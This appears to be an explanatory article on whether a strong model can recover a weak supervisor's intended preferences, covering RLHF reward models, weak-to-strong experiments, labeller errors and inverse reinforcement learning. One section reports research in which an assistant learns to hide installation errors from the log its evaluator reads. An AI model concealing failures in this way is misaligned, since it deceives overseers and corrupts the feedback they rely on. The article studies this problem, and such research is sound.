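# Can a stronger model recover preferences its weaker supervisor holds but cannot articulate?

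## What the question asks and how it is studied

One of the main ways developers teach AI models what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person compares two replies to the same message and marks the better one, a model learns to predict these choices, and an assistant learns to write replies that the model predicts people will like. This works well as long as the person can tell a good reply from a bad one, which is harder when the assistant is more capable than the person. In that case, the person or smaller model that supplies the labels is called a *weak supervisor*, and the more capable model that learns from them is called a *strong student*. Much of the research on this arrangement concerns tasks with a right answer that the supervisor fails to find. Preferences add a difficulty, because a supervisor may want something fairly definite, be unable to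 put it into words, and label some examples in ways that contradict it.

### A labeller and her mistakes

Suppose a labeller compares pairs of replies to people who are ill and marks the one she would rather the patient received. She usually puts candour above comfort. When a man with advanced cancer asks whether the next round of chemotherapy will cure him, she prefers the reply that tells him it almost certainly will not. But when a patient writes the night after her diagnosis and asks only how to tell her children, the labeller prefers a reply that leaves out the survival rates. She has a *tacit preference* about when candour should give way, meaning that it shows in her choices but she cannot state a rule that fits them.

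*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to locate such a preference by dividing what people prefer in a text into four parts: what a program can check, what written criteria can capture, what a model can learn only from the judgments themselves, and a remainder of noise and personal taste. For a much-cited academic paper, its examples of the first three are reproducible experiments, comparison with appropriate baselines and elegant presentation. For a reply to a patient, a program could check whether it names the diagnosis, and a written criterion could cover whether it answers the patient's question. The labeller's line between candour and comfort would belong in the third part if other people draw it where she does. If only she draws it there, the scheme puts it in the remainder with the noise, even though it is exactly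 what a student with a single supervisor needs to learn.

Some of her labels are wrong by her own standards. She believes that Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, is nearly always fatal, but treatment cures most patients. So when one reply tells a patient that the outlook is good and the other prepares him for death, she takes the first for false comfort and labels the second as better. She applied her values correctly, but relied on a false belief. A *factual mistake* is a label that is wrong because the supervisor has a false or missing belief about the options.

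She also mislabels some pairs even though her beliefs about the options are correct. These *inconsistent labels* conflict with her other labels. Some are *random lapses*, which nothing in the pair predicts. For example, she misreads a pair and marks the evasive reply, after marking the candid one in a dozen similar pairs. Others are *patterned errors*, which some feature of the pair predicts. She often picks a long evasive answer over a short candid one, but would choose the candid one if they were equally long. Factual mistakes can also be patterned. Her false belief about Hodgkin lymphoma causes repeated labeling errors, and the name of the disease predicts which pairs are affected.

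Real labellers have similar faults. Studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) find that longer replies are overrepresented among the chosen ones in preference datasets and that annotators reward flattery. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds fatigue, labels that drift over time, and a preference for fluent wrong answers over right ones. Real cases are sometimes harder to classify than the invented ones. For *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two medical chatbots, Max and Verity, the second of which refused to prescribe medication. Several participants said that a consultation without a prescription lacked value, and they found Max more credible. They might have held a false belief about what helps a sick person, or sincerely wanted to leave a consultation with something in hand, and nobody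 could tell which from the choice alone.

### What there is to recover

The *intended preference* is the ranking the labeller would give if she knew the relevant facts and applied her own values without lapses. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He distinguished a person's actual preferences, which choices and statements reveal, from their *informed preferences*, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia, and his actual preference is for medication B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. B would do almost nothing for him and medication A is the best treatment, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi treated weakness of will similarly. If an addict decides, after careful thought about the facts, that he should give up his drug,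 that is his informed preference, even if he rarely resists the urge.

Harsanyi's account and the idea of an intended preference both respect the person's own values. The correct label for a Hodgkin lymphoma pair is the one this woman would give if she knew the prognosis, even if a doctor who values reassurance more would choose differently. Nobody can observe such a preference, which is why Harsanyi called informed preferences theoretical constructs. Some doubt that one always exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations express no settled preference. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the practice of reconstructing what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly.

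Recovering the intended preference, if it exists, means agreeing with it on new cases, including those where the supervisor's own label would differ. Suppose the labeller would mislabel 20 of 100 new pairs of replies. A student that predicted her labels perfectly would agree with her intended preference on only 80 pairs. A student that had recovered the preference would contradict her labels on the other 20, so scoring both students against her labels would favour the wrong one. The student does not have to write down the rule she could not state, only rank the replies as the rule would.

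### Reward models

The model that learns from her labels is usually a *reward model*, which learns from comparisons to score how good a response is. It reads a message and a reply and returns a single number. The labels contain no such numbers, only choices, and the usual bridge between the two is a formula from the statistician's study of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

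Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training as a search for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the labeller's choice. If the reply she chose is a point ahead, the penalty is 0.31. If it is a point behind, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises its score and lowers the other reply's score.

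Only the difference between the two replies' scores counts, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a score as an absolute amount of value and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. The formula is a local approximation to a more complicated process, so using it does not require believing that human values are really a single number.

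The approximation allows for inconsistency, since it expects a person to choose the lower-scoring reply some of the time, but it does not represent bias separately. Suppose a labeller sees many pairs in which both replies are equally candid and equally sound, but one is longer, and she chooses the longer one 73% of the time. The scores that best fit her choices put the longer reply one point ahead. This is an excellent fit by the measure used in training, although she would consider it a mistake. The formula has a single score, r, which includes everything that influences her choices, whether or not she values it. Forcibly removing the effect of length does not solve the problem, because people sometimes have good reasons to want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods of weakening the link between length and reward that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts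 where annotators did favour the longer response.

### The weak-to-strong design

With a human labeller there is no answer key, so an experimenter cannot easily tell whether a student model has recovered what the labeller meant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) wanted to know how people might supervise models much smarter than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they studied this by analogy, using a small model in place of the person. Their procedure has three steps.

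1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, then have it label examples it has not seen. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the small model's labels alone. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the labels are not holding it back.

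They ran this on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For the comparisons, they fitted reward models with the formula above. The small model learned from half of the human comparisons and labelled the other half with probabilities, such as "73% for A" where a person would have marked A.

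To compare results across tasks they defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (ceiling performance − weak performance)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test pairs, the student that learned from it on 70%, and the ceiling model on 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it learned as well from weak labels as it would have from correct ones. PGR can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes erratic when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5% for one student that learned judgments of harmlessness. A PGR that large is possible only if the supervisor and ceiling are within a few points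 of each other, so any striking PGR is worth checking against the raw accuracies.

In the original experiments, students usually beat their supervisors, though by much less on the preference comparisons than on the language benchmarks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses the same design to test training methods invented by a team of AI agents. It grades the methods by PGR on several tasks, including chat preferences, with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of four billion.

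### Extrapolating the values or copying the errors

There is no obvious reason for a student to be more accurate than the labels it learns from. Le and colleagues write out the training penalty for probabilistic labels, and it is lowest when the student gives every pair the same probability as the supervisor did. Burns and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should lead to perfect *imitation of the supervisor*, where the student predicts what the supervisor would say, errors included, and the PGR is zero. A reward model that imitated the labeller in this way would favour candour, except about Hodgkin lymphoma or when the evasive reply is long.

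The hope for something better rests on the student's pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that a large pretrained model should already represent many of the distinctions that matter, so the labels need only indicate which one is right. They use the term *weak-to-strong generalization* for cases where a student that has learned only from a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes one version of the hope, which is that if the feedback comes close enough to what people intend, the simplest way to fit it may be to adopt the intended behaviour. A general respect for candour, tempered by kindness, does look simpler than the same respect with a list of odd exceptions. But "whatever this woman would mark" is also a simple description for a model that predicts people well, and it fits her labels better.

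Results from small models may not carry over to people, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think and say, whereas nothing in pretraining taught the students in their experiments to mimic a small model. Those students may therefore be less likely to copy their supervisor than a student with a human teacher would be. The pretraining text also contained human-level work on many of the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

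The preference task is also limited because its "correct" labels are the choices of human labellers, who are in the same position as the woman with the patients. A student with a PGR of 1 would predict those choices as well as a model trained on them directly, and if the labellers favoured long replies too much, predicting that bias would count as success. The experiment measures the small supervisor's errors against the labellers' choices, so it doesn't measure how far those choices fall short of what the labellers intended.

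Burns and colleagues list "No need to solve human values" among the assumptions behind their alignment plan. They mean that a superhuman research model can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about values and how to aggregate them, though they do not take their assumptions to be valid by default. They most hoped to elicit judgments such as whether a statement is true or whether a piece of code has a security hole, which a capable strong model (the student) may know better than its supervisor does. But when candour should yield to comfort, by a particular supervisor's standards, is a fact about her. The student has to infer it from her labels and its *prior*, which is what it expects about human values before it sees the labels.

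## Telling a factual mistake from an inconsistent value

When the labeller picks the reply that prepares a man with Hodgkin lymphoma for death, we can't tell from her label alone whether she held a false belief, was swayed by the reply's length or made a random mistake. Each cause needs a different correction, and the wrong correction can teach the student something worse than the original error.

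### A belief, a value and a slip

Her choice has three ingredients. She forms a belief about each reply, such as how truthful and how comforting it is. She gives each of these qualities a weight, which expresses her values. Then a slip may push the result up or down. The score she gives a reply at the moment of labelling is

score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + e

where each b is the amount of a quality that she believes the reply has, each w is the weight she gives that quality, and e is the slip. She marks the reply with the higher score. Her intended preference comes from the same formula with the true amounts, the weights she would stand by, and no slip.

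Suppose she gives truthfulness a weight of 2 and comfort a weight of 1. The hopeful reply is both true and comforting, so it should score 3, and the grim reply is neither, so it should score 0. But she thinks the hopeful reply is false and the grim one is true, so she gives the hopeful reply 1 point and the grim reply 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she then chooses the grim reply about 73% of the time, even though her weights are correct.

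She could produce the same label while knowing the prognosis. If the grim reply were much longer and its length swayed her by four points, it would again lead by one point. Without that bias, the hopeful reply would lead by only three points, and under the formula she would still mark the grim one about one time in twenty. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example. A person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects.

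If the cause is a false belief, the student should keep her weights and replace the belief. The label is still good evidence about those weights. If length swayed her, the student should discount the effect of length. If she slipped, more labels will correct for the error. More labels don't correct a false belief, and a hundred labels on Hodgkin lymphoma would only make the student more certain of the wrong answer. If the student mistook the belief for a value, it would conclude that she prefers answers that frighten these patients.

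### Asking again

The simplest way to find the cause is to go back to her. An experimenter can repeat the question, supply the missing fact, or reword the replies. If she chose the grim reply the first time, these are the answers to expect:

| Cause of the first label | Same pair, a month later | After she learns the cure rate | Replies cut to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the disease | Grim | Hopeful | Grim |
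| Pull of length | Grim | Grim | Hopeful |
| Slip | Hopeful | Hopeful | Hopeful |
| A value she would stand by | Grim | Grim | Grim |

A slip tends to disappear on relabeling whatever the experimenter changes, so the experimenter first has to show the pairs again with nothing changed. Suppose the supervisor labels 100 Hodgkin pairs, and 10 labels change when she sees the same pairs again. If 70 labels change in a matched set after she learns the cure rate, learning it probably accounts for about 60 of those changes.

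Asking the same question twice cannot distinguish a false belief from a settled value, because both produce the same answer each time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented annotators who check claims. One lacks medical knowledge and twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The same annotator accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it on the second pass, so repetition exposes this error but not the one about vitamin D.

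People change their answers when asked again, though less than they differ from each other. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators scored some of their images a second time. Each annotator's two sets of scores correlated at 0.788 on average, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Even a small shift could reverse a choice between two nearly tied responses.

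A changed answer may also be part of a pattern rather than a random lapse. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then did it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. Both readings went through much the same functions, but one started them a step later than the other. The study covered only one expert and three texts.

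When the labeller is given a missing fact, she may change her answer to please whoever corrected her, so it helps to include pairs about other diseases and check that those labels don't change. An unchanged label is harder to interpret, because she may not believe the statistic or may hold a second false belief, for instance that patients who hear good news stop their treatment. Someone also has to know which fact is missing. A strong student may know far more about lymphoma than she does, but then she has to decide whether to trust the student.

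Rewording shows whether a feature such as length affected her choice, but not whether it should have. If she chose the long reply because she took its length as a sign that the writer checked the facts, evidence that the short reply is just as accurate should remove the effect. If she chose it because she thinks this patient needs the detail, her choice reflects her values. She can decide for herself whether length should count if someone shows her both choices and lets her revise one.

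### Inferring the cause from behaviour

Asking again is slow, and impossible when the people who gave the labels are no longer available. The alternative is to describe the possible mistakes mathematically and work out which combination of values, beliefs and weaknesses best explains what a person did. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried this with an imaginary person walking through a small grid of streets to lunch at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store.

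Their model describes the walker by how much she values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, how steeply she discounts later rewards, and how noisy her choices are. It represents temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k sets the strength of the effect. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives. The algorithm calculates how probable the observed route would be for each of many possible walkers, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each description.

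In one route, the walker heads towards the vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way, even though another donut store was nearer to where she started. She may have set out for the cafe and given in to temptation. That explanation works only if she values the cafe more than the donuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted. Or she may have wanted donuts all along and not known that the nearer store was open.

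Another walker takes a long route to the cafe that keeps her away from the donuts. She may have been avoiding temptation. Or, if the noodle shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe. The second explanation works only if she likes noodles and was fairly sure the shop was open.

A single route doesn't show which of these accounts is right, so telling them apart depends largely on background knowledge. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker had accurate knowledge, and showed them earlier trips that suggested she liked the cafe. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other participants, who had neither piece of information, more often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences. Without that information, the model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation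 fits the route only for a narrow range of values.

In the last experiment, the walker ended up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. Both percentages are close to 50%, and the human one has a margin of error of seven points. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that what a person chooses most often need not be what she values most. Because the walker was imaginary and had no real preference to check, the experiment measured success by agreement with participants' guesses.

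A route has many steps, so the detour can be evidence of temptation, but a preference label records only one choice. To make the same kind of inference, a student would need many labels on pairs where the labeller's beliefs differ. It would also need a roughly correct model of her mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Given six days of her putting it off, a model that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned that conclusion a high probability.

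They also point out that such an error may barely reduce predictive accuracy. If someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which she enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. Likewise, if one pair in a hundred concerned Hodgkin lymphoma, two reward models could have almost the same accuracy but give those patients opposite answers.

### When the evaluator does not see what happened

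Some false beliefs arise because the evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log a person uses to judge its work. If the person thinks hidden errors are unlikely, she will rate a clean log above one that shows a failure. Ordinary RLHF treats her ratings as if she had seen everything, so it rewards the hidden failure and the assistant learns to hide errors. If she is too suspicious of clean logs, the assistant may instead learn to fill the log with details she would rather not read.

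The proposed remedy is to include her beliefs in the calculation. Let G list how much she values each possible course of events, and let B be a table of the probabilities she assigns to those events after each thing she might see. Her choices depend only on the product BG, which gives the value she expects. If a change in values G′ satisfies BG′ = 0, then G and G + G′ lead to the same choices. Lang and colleagues prove that when B is known and labels are unlimited, her choices determine G up to a constant and changes of this kind. They call the set of such changes that the environment allows the *ambiguity*.

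In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose the person considers the two cases equally likely. She would give the same labels whether she valued the installation without suppression at 10 and the one with suppression at 0, or the reverse, because only the average of 5 affects her choices. More labels of the same kind therefore cannot determine which one she prefers.

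In four small simulated cases, training that took account of the person's beliefs found the best behaviour three times, and ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. The experimenters also knew the person's beliefs exactly in these simulations. But a further theorem shows that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the model of those beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

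People do not assign probabilities to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs as amounts of particular features, as in the scoring formula above. Feedback then determines the person's values if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of feature combinations that she believed she saw. Their main analysis also assumes that somebody knows both the features and her beliefs, and that she can report her scores directly.

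The labeller's mistaken label can meet this condition. Suppose the student correctly models the labeller as believing that Hodgkin lymphoma is fatal. She chooses the grim reply 73% of the time, which implies that truthfulness outweighs comfort by one point. In another set of pairs, about a disease she understands, the replies are equally comforting but only one is truthful, and she chooses the truthful one 88% of the time. This implies that truthfulness is worth two points, so comfort is worth one. Under the true prognosis, the hopeful reply is both truthful and comforting, so the student scores it three points higher and reaches the answer she intended.

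A student that knows the prognosis but wrongly assumes that she knows it too would conclude that she dislikes comforting people. It would see her reject a truthful and comforting reply by one point, so the weights for truthfulness and comfort would have to add up to −1. Since truthfulness has a weight of 2, comfort would need a weight of −3. The student's medical knowledge makes this error possible, because the student attributes that knowledge to her.

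Even a perfect model of the labeller's beliefs cannot reveal her preferences about something she never notices. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who reads four blocks of code and misses the security vulnerability in one of them. Because she never believes she has seen a vulnerability, her feedback is equally consistent with hating vulnerabilities and liking them. If she also sees a block where she does notice the vulnerability, the ambiguity disappears, even though she still misreads the other block. The training data must therefore include some cases in which the labeller recognises each kind of problem the student will have to judge.

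The hard part is obtaining the model of her beliefs. Lang and Forré offer two preliminary ideas, which are to prompt or fine-tune a capable model to think like a human evaluator, or to use an earlier, less capable version of it that might share the evaluator's blind spots. But their method depends on the model representing the situation internally as the person does, and a model can imitate her answers without doing so.

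### Labels from many people

Most preference datasets combine labels from many people, so two labels can conflict without either person being inconsistent. In an example from Chew and colleagues, one annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, and both stand by their answers later. Both also consider sarcasm offensive, but one repeatedly fails to spot it in "Whatever you say, boss," so that annotator's label is stable but wrong by their own standard.

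*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates errors from legitimate variation by having annotators review their own earlier judgments. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names, including their own, and decided whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

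The annotators stood by about 89% of the reasons they had written. Even so, 188 of the 500 items had at least one label that counted as an error. Removing the reasons that annotators had written but later rejected raised agreement between them from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Much of the disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item.

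This second round mixed two of the tests described earlier. The annotators reconsidered an old question and also read other people's arguments, so a rejected label might have been a slip or might have rested on something its author had overlooked. In one item, the first sentence said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said it could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected that label, but two colleagues accepted it, so a majority vote could have kept an answer its own author no longer believed.

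Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data with two definitions of error. The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, while the odds of rejecting one's own earlier answer were about a third lower. The first result is partly circular, because the measure of ambiguity came from the annotations themselves. The second still suggests that people who disagreed over an unclear item were not especially unsure of their own readings.

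Standard reward-model training ignores this distinction. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, instructions or state of mind. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen options, the learned scores rank the options by their *Borda count*. An option's Borda count, named after the voting rule, is the average probability that it beats the other options.

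A Borda count mostly reflects how often people prefer something, rather than how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students. Suppose reading about the grant loses 80 wealthier students one point of value each and gains 20 poorer students ten points each. Mentioning it adds an average of 1.2 points per student, but 80% of the labels are against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

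Pooling comparisons does less harm when the hidden influence is random. If that influence adds noise with the same distribution to every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value under mild conditions. Many random lapses fit this description, but a false belief about one disease or a lasting disagreement between groups does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

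Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the problem on a dataset in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others rewarded avoiding harm. Reward models scored pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, and the model trained on both sets of labels did so in 25.1%. The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the visible text explained 0.89 of the variation for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the mixture. A wide range is a warning that something is missing, but two people who steadily disagree can produce the same range as one person who wavers. Telling these cases apart requires a dataset that records who gave each label and repeats some questions.

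### Words that mix fact and value

All of this assumes that a belief can be separated from a value, and some words seem to combine them. Suppose the labeller rejects a reply as "harmful" because it supports a man who wants to stop chemotherapy. She may mean that he will die sooner, that he would be wrong to give up, or both. Lang and Forré show that any feedback fits a model with a single feature, "goodness", in which the person values goodness but is sometimes mistaken about how much of it is present. In that model, every wrong label is a factual mistake. Another modeller could assume that she has accurate beliefs and peculiar values, and no one could tell from the labels alone who was right. Lang and colleagues note that learning a person's values together with how she makes choices requires further assumptions.

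The best solution is to choose features that people can check without already knowing her values. Lang and Forré consider a belief model useful only if it is easier to know than the values it is meant to reveal, and "goodness" fails that requirement. Whether another round of chemotherapy would prolong this man's life is a better feature, because medical evidence can bear on it whether or not she approves of his decision. If she learns that it would not and withdraws her objection, the objection came from a belief about the facts. If she accepts this and every other medical fact about his case but still calls the reply harmful because he should keep fighting, her objection expresses a value. This comparison shows how her ranking changes when she knows more, without requiring anyone to decide what "harmful" really means.

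Facts can also change the weights. If she learns what the last rounds of treatment are like, she may come to care less about a few extra weeks of life. The student should still learn her new ranking for this patient. But it can no longer correct her other labels by replacing a false belief and keeping her old weights, because she formed those weights before she knew what the treatment involved.

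## Why choices alone do not reveal values

In each attempt to infer a person's values from her behaviour, an experimenter first had to describe the mistakes the person might make. Economics has the oldest theory of how much an observer can infer without such a description.

### What consistent choices show

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study demand without guessing what goes on in a buyer's head. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase *reveals* a preference for the first. An observer can then look for contradictions. Suppose she spends $10 a week on packets of coffee and tea, and the prices change:

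| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What she buys for $10 | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | $8 |

In week 1 she bought the tea-heavy basket although the coffee-heavy one would have cost $2 less, so she seems to prefer the tea-heavy one. In week 2 she bought the coffee-heavy basket although the tea-heavy one would have cost $2 less, which suggests the opposite preference. No ranking in which more is better fits both purchases. They violate the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, which also rules out contradictions over longer chains. For example, if her purchases imply that she prefers basket A to B and B to C, the axiom rules out her buying C when A would have cost less.

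Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a shopper's purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when she could have been maximising some utility function, which gives every basket a score, within her budget. His *efficiency index* measures how serious the violations are. The observer counts a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and lowers e from 1 until the contradictions disappear. Here that happens at 0.8, so she behaved as if she were wasting up to 20% of her money. A consistent shopper scores 1, but a careless one may too if the test is too easy. For example, if only her budget changes, even a shopper who spends it all at random cannot violate the axiom.

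Replies to patients have no prices, but the labeller can still contradict herself by marking A over B, B over C and C over A. If she always picks the longer reply, she will never produce such a cycle, because lengths have an order. A consistency test detects only choices that conflict with each other, so she will pass it despite her bias. An observer may conclude that she acts as if she were maximising something, but that could be word count rather than anything she values.

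### Unlimited data

In 2015 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether more data would solve the problem. In the easiest version he could devise, an AI system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

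The labeller's table would contain her label for every possible pair of replies. A student that had it would predict her perfectly and repeat all her errors. To do better, it must decide which entries to override, which requires a model of her mistakes. Predictive accuracy, the usual basis for choosing between models, doesn't help here, because a model that correctly separates her mistakes from her values predicts the same labels as one that treats every mistake as a value.

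Christiano did not expect a description of human error to be easier to write than a complete description of human behaviour. He also did not expect a principled theory of the brain to solve the problem, because what the brain optimises is most likely something like reproductive success. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. These models are much less likely to work for designing a city or running a company.

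### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer already knows a person's *policy*, π, which gives her action in every situation. A hidden *reward* and a hidden *planner* produce this policy. The reward, R, is how much she values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy, and it contains all her good reasoning and biases. A pair of planner and reward fits her behaviour if p(R) = π.

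Every possible reward is compatible with the observed policy π, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, and an AI system that acts on the wrong one may do great harm by the person's own standards. The proof is so short that it looks like a trick. Most of the paper explains why the normal scientific response, preferring simpler explanations, does not solve the problem.

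Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour exactly, though nobody would accept them as a description of her. In the *fully rational* pair, the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and the planner chooses the action with the highest reward. In the *indifferent* pair, the reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces her policy π regardless of the reward. In the *reversed* pair, the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and the planner chooses the action with the lowest reward.

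They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair can also produce π by running the planner on the reward, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Adding a few instructions to that shortest program produces any of the three absurd pairs. Their programs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length, and the intended pair cannot be much simpler than they are.

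Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, and give arguments, that the intended pair has a longer description. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A description of her policy does not determine any of this, so the intended pair must contain the extra information.

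They prove that simplicity cannot distinguish the intended pair from its mirror image, in which the person wants the exact opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way, because two minus signs turn one into the other. These results depend on using a computer language in which such operations are short. Someone could contrive a language that makes the intended pair shortest, but only by already knowing which pair is right. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help.

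The labeller's fondness for long replies shows what is at stake. Suppose a candid reply is worth two points to her, and the longer reply in a pair gets three more points that she would call a mistake. Leaving slips aside, she marks a long evasive reply over a short candid one, by three points to two. If the replies are equally long, she marks the candid one. At least five accounts fit these labels, but they give different advice about which reply is better for her:

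| Account | What she values | How she marks a reply | Short candid or long evasive? | Candid or evasive, equal length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Candour +2 | Adds 3 for length, takes the highest | Short candid | Candid |
| Fully rational | Candour +2, length +3 | Takes the highest | Long evasive | Candid |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | No difference | No difference |
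| Reversed | Candour −2, length −3 | Takes the lowest | Short candid | Evasive |
| Mirror image of the intended account | Candour −2 | Flips her values, adds 3 for length, takes the highest | Long evasive | Evasive |

An ordinary reward model, with its single score, uses the fully rational account with some noise added. Rohin Shah, who later tried to learn people's biases from data, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan why the noise cannot account for a bias like hers. Random errors are unlikely to go the same way every time, so if a person always makes the same mistake, a model that allows only for noise will more readily fit her choices by treating the result as what she wanted.

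In this small example, the intended account differs from the fully rational one only in treating the three points for length as a mistake. The student could learn this from one sentence stating it, but not from any number of labels.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

The theorem allows any planner, however strange. Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from behaviour, usually assumes a specific planner, often *noisy rationality*, in which a person takes better actions more often than worse ones. Real people do not fit this exactly, so in practice it matters how much a small error in the assumption distorts the inferred rewards.

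*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in a learner's assumptions about how a person chooses can greatly distort the values it infers. A learner that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee against any error in that assumption. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can safely misjudge how noisy the person's choices are. But if it is even slightly wrong about how she discounts the future, or about how the world responds to her actions, the error in the inferred reward can reach 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

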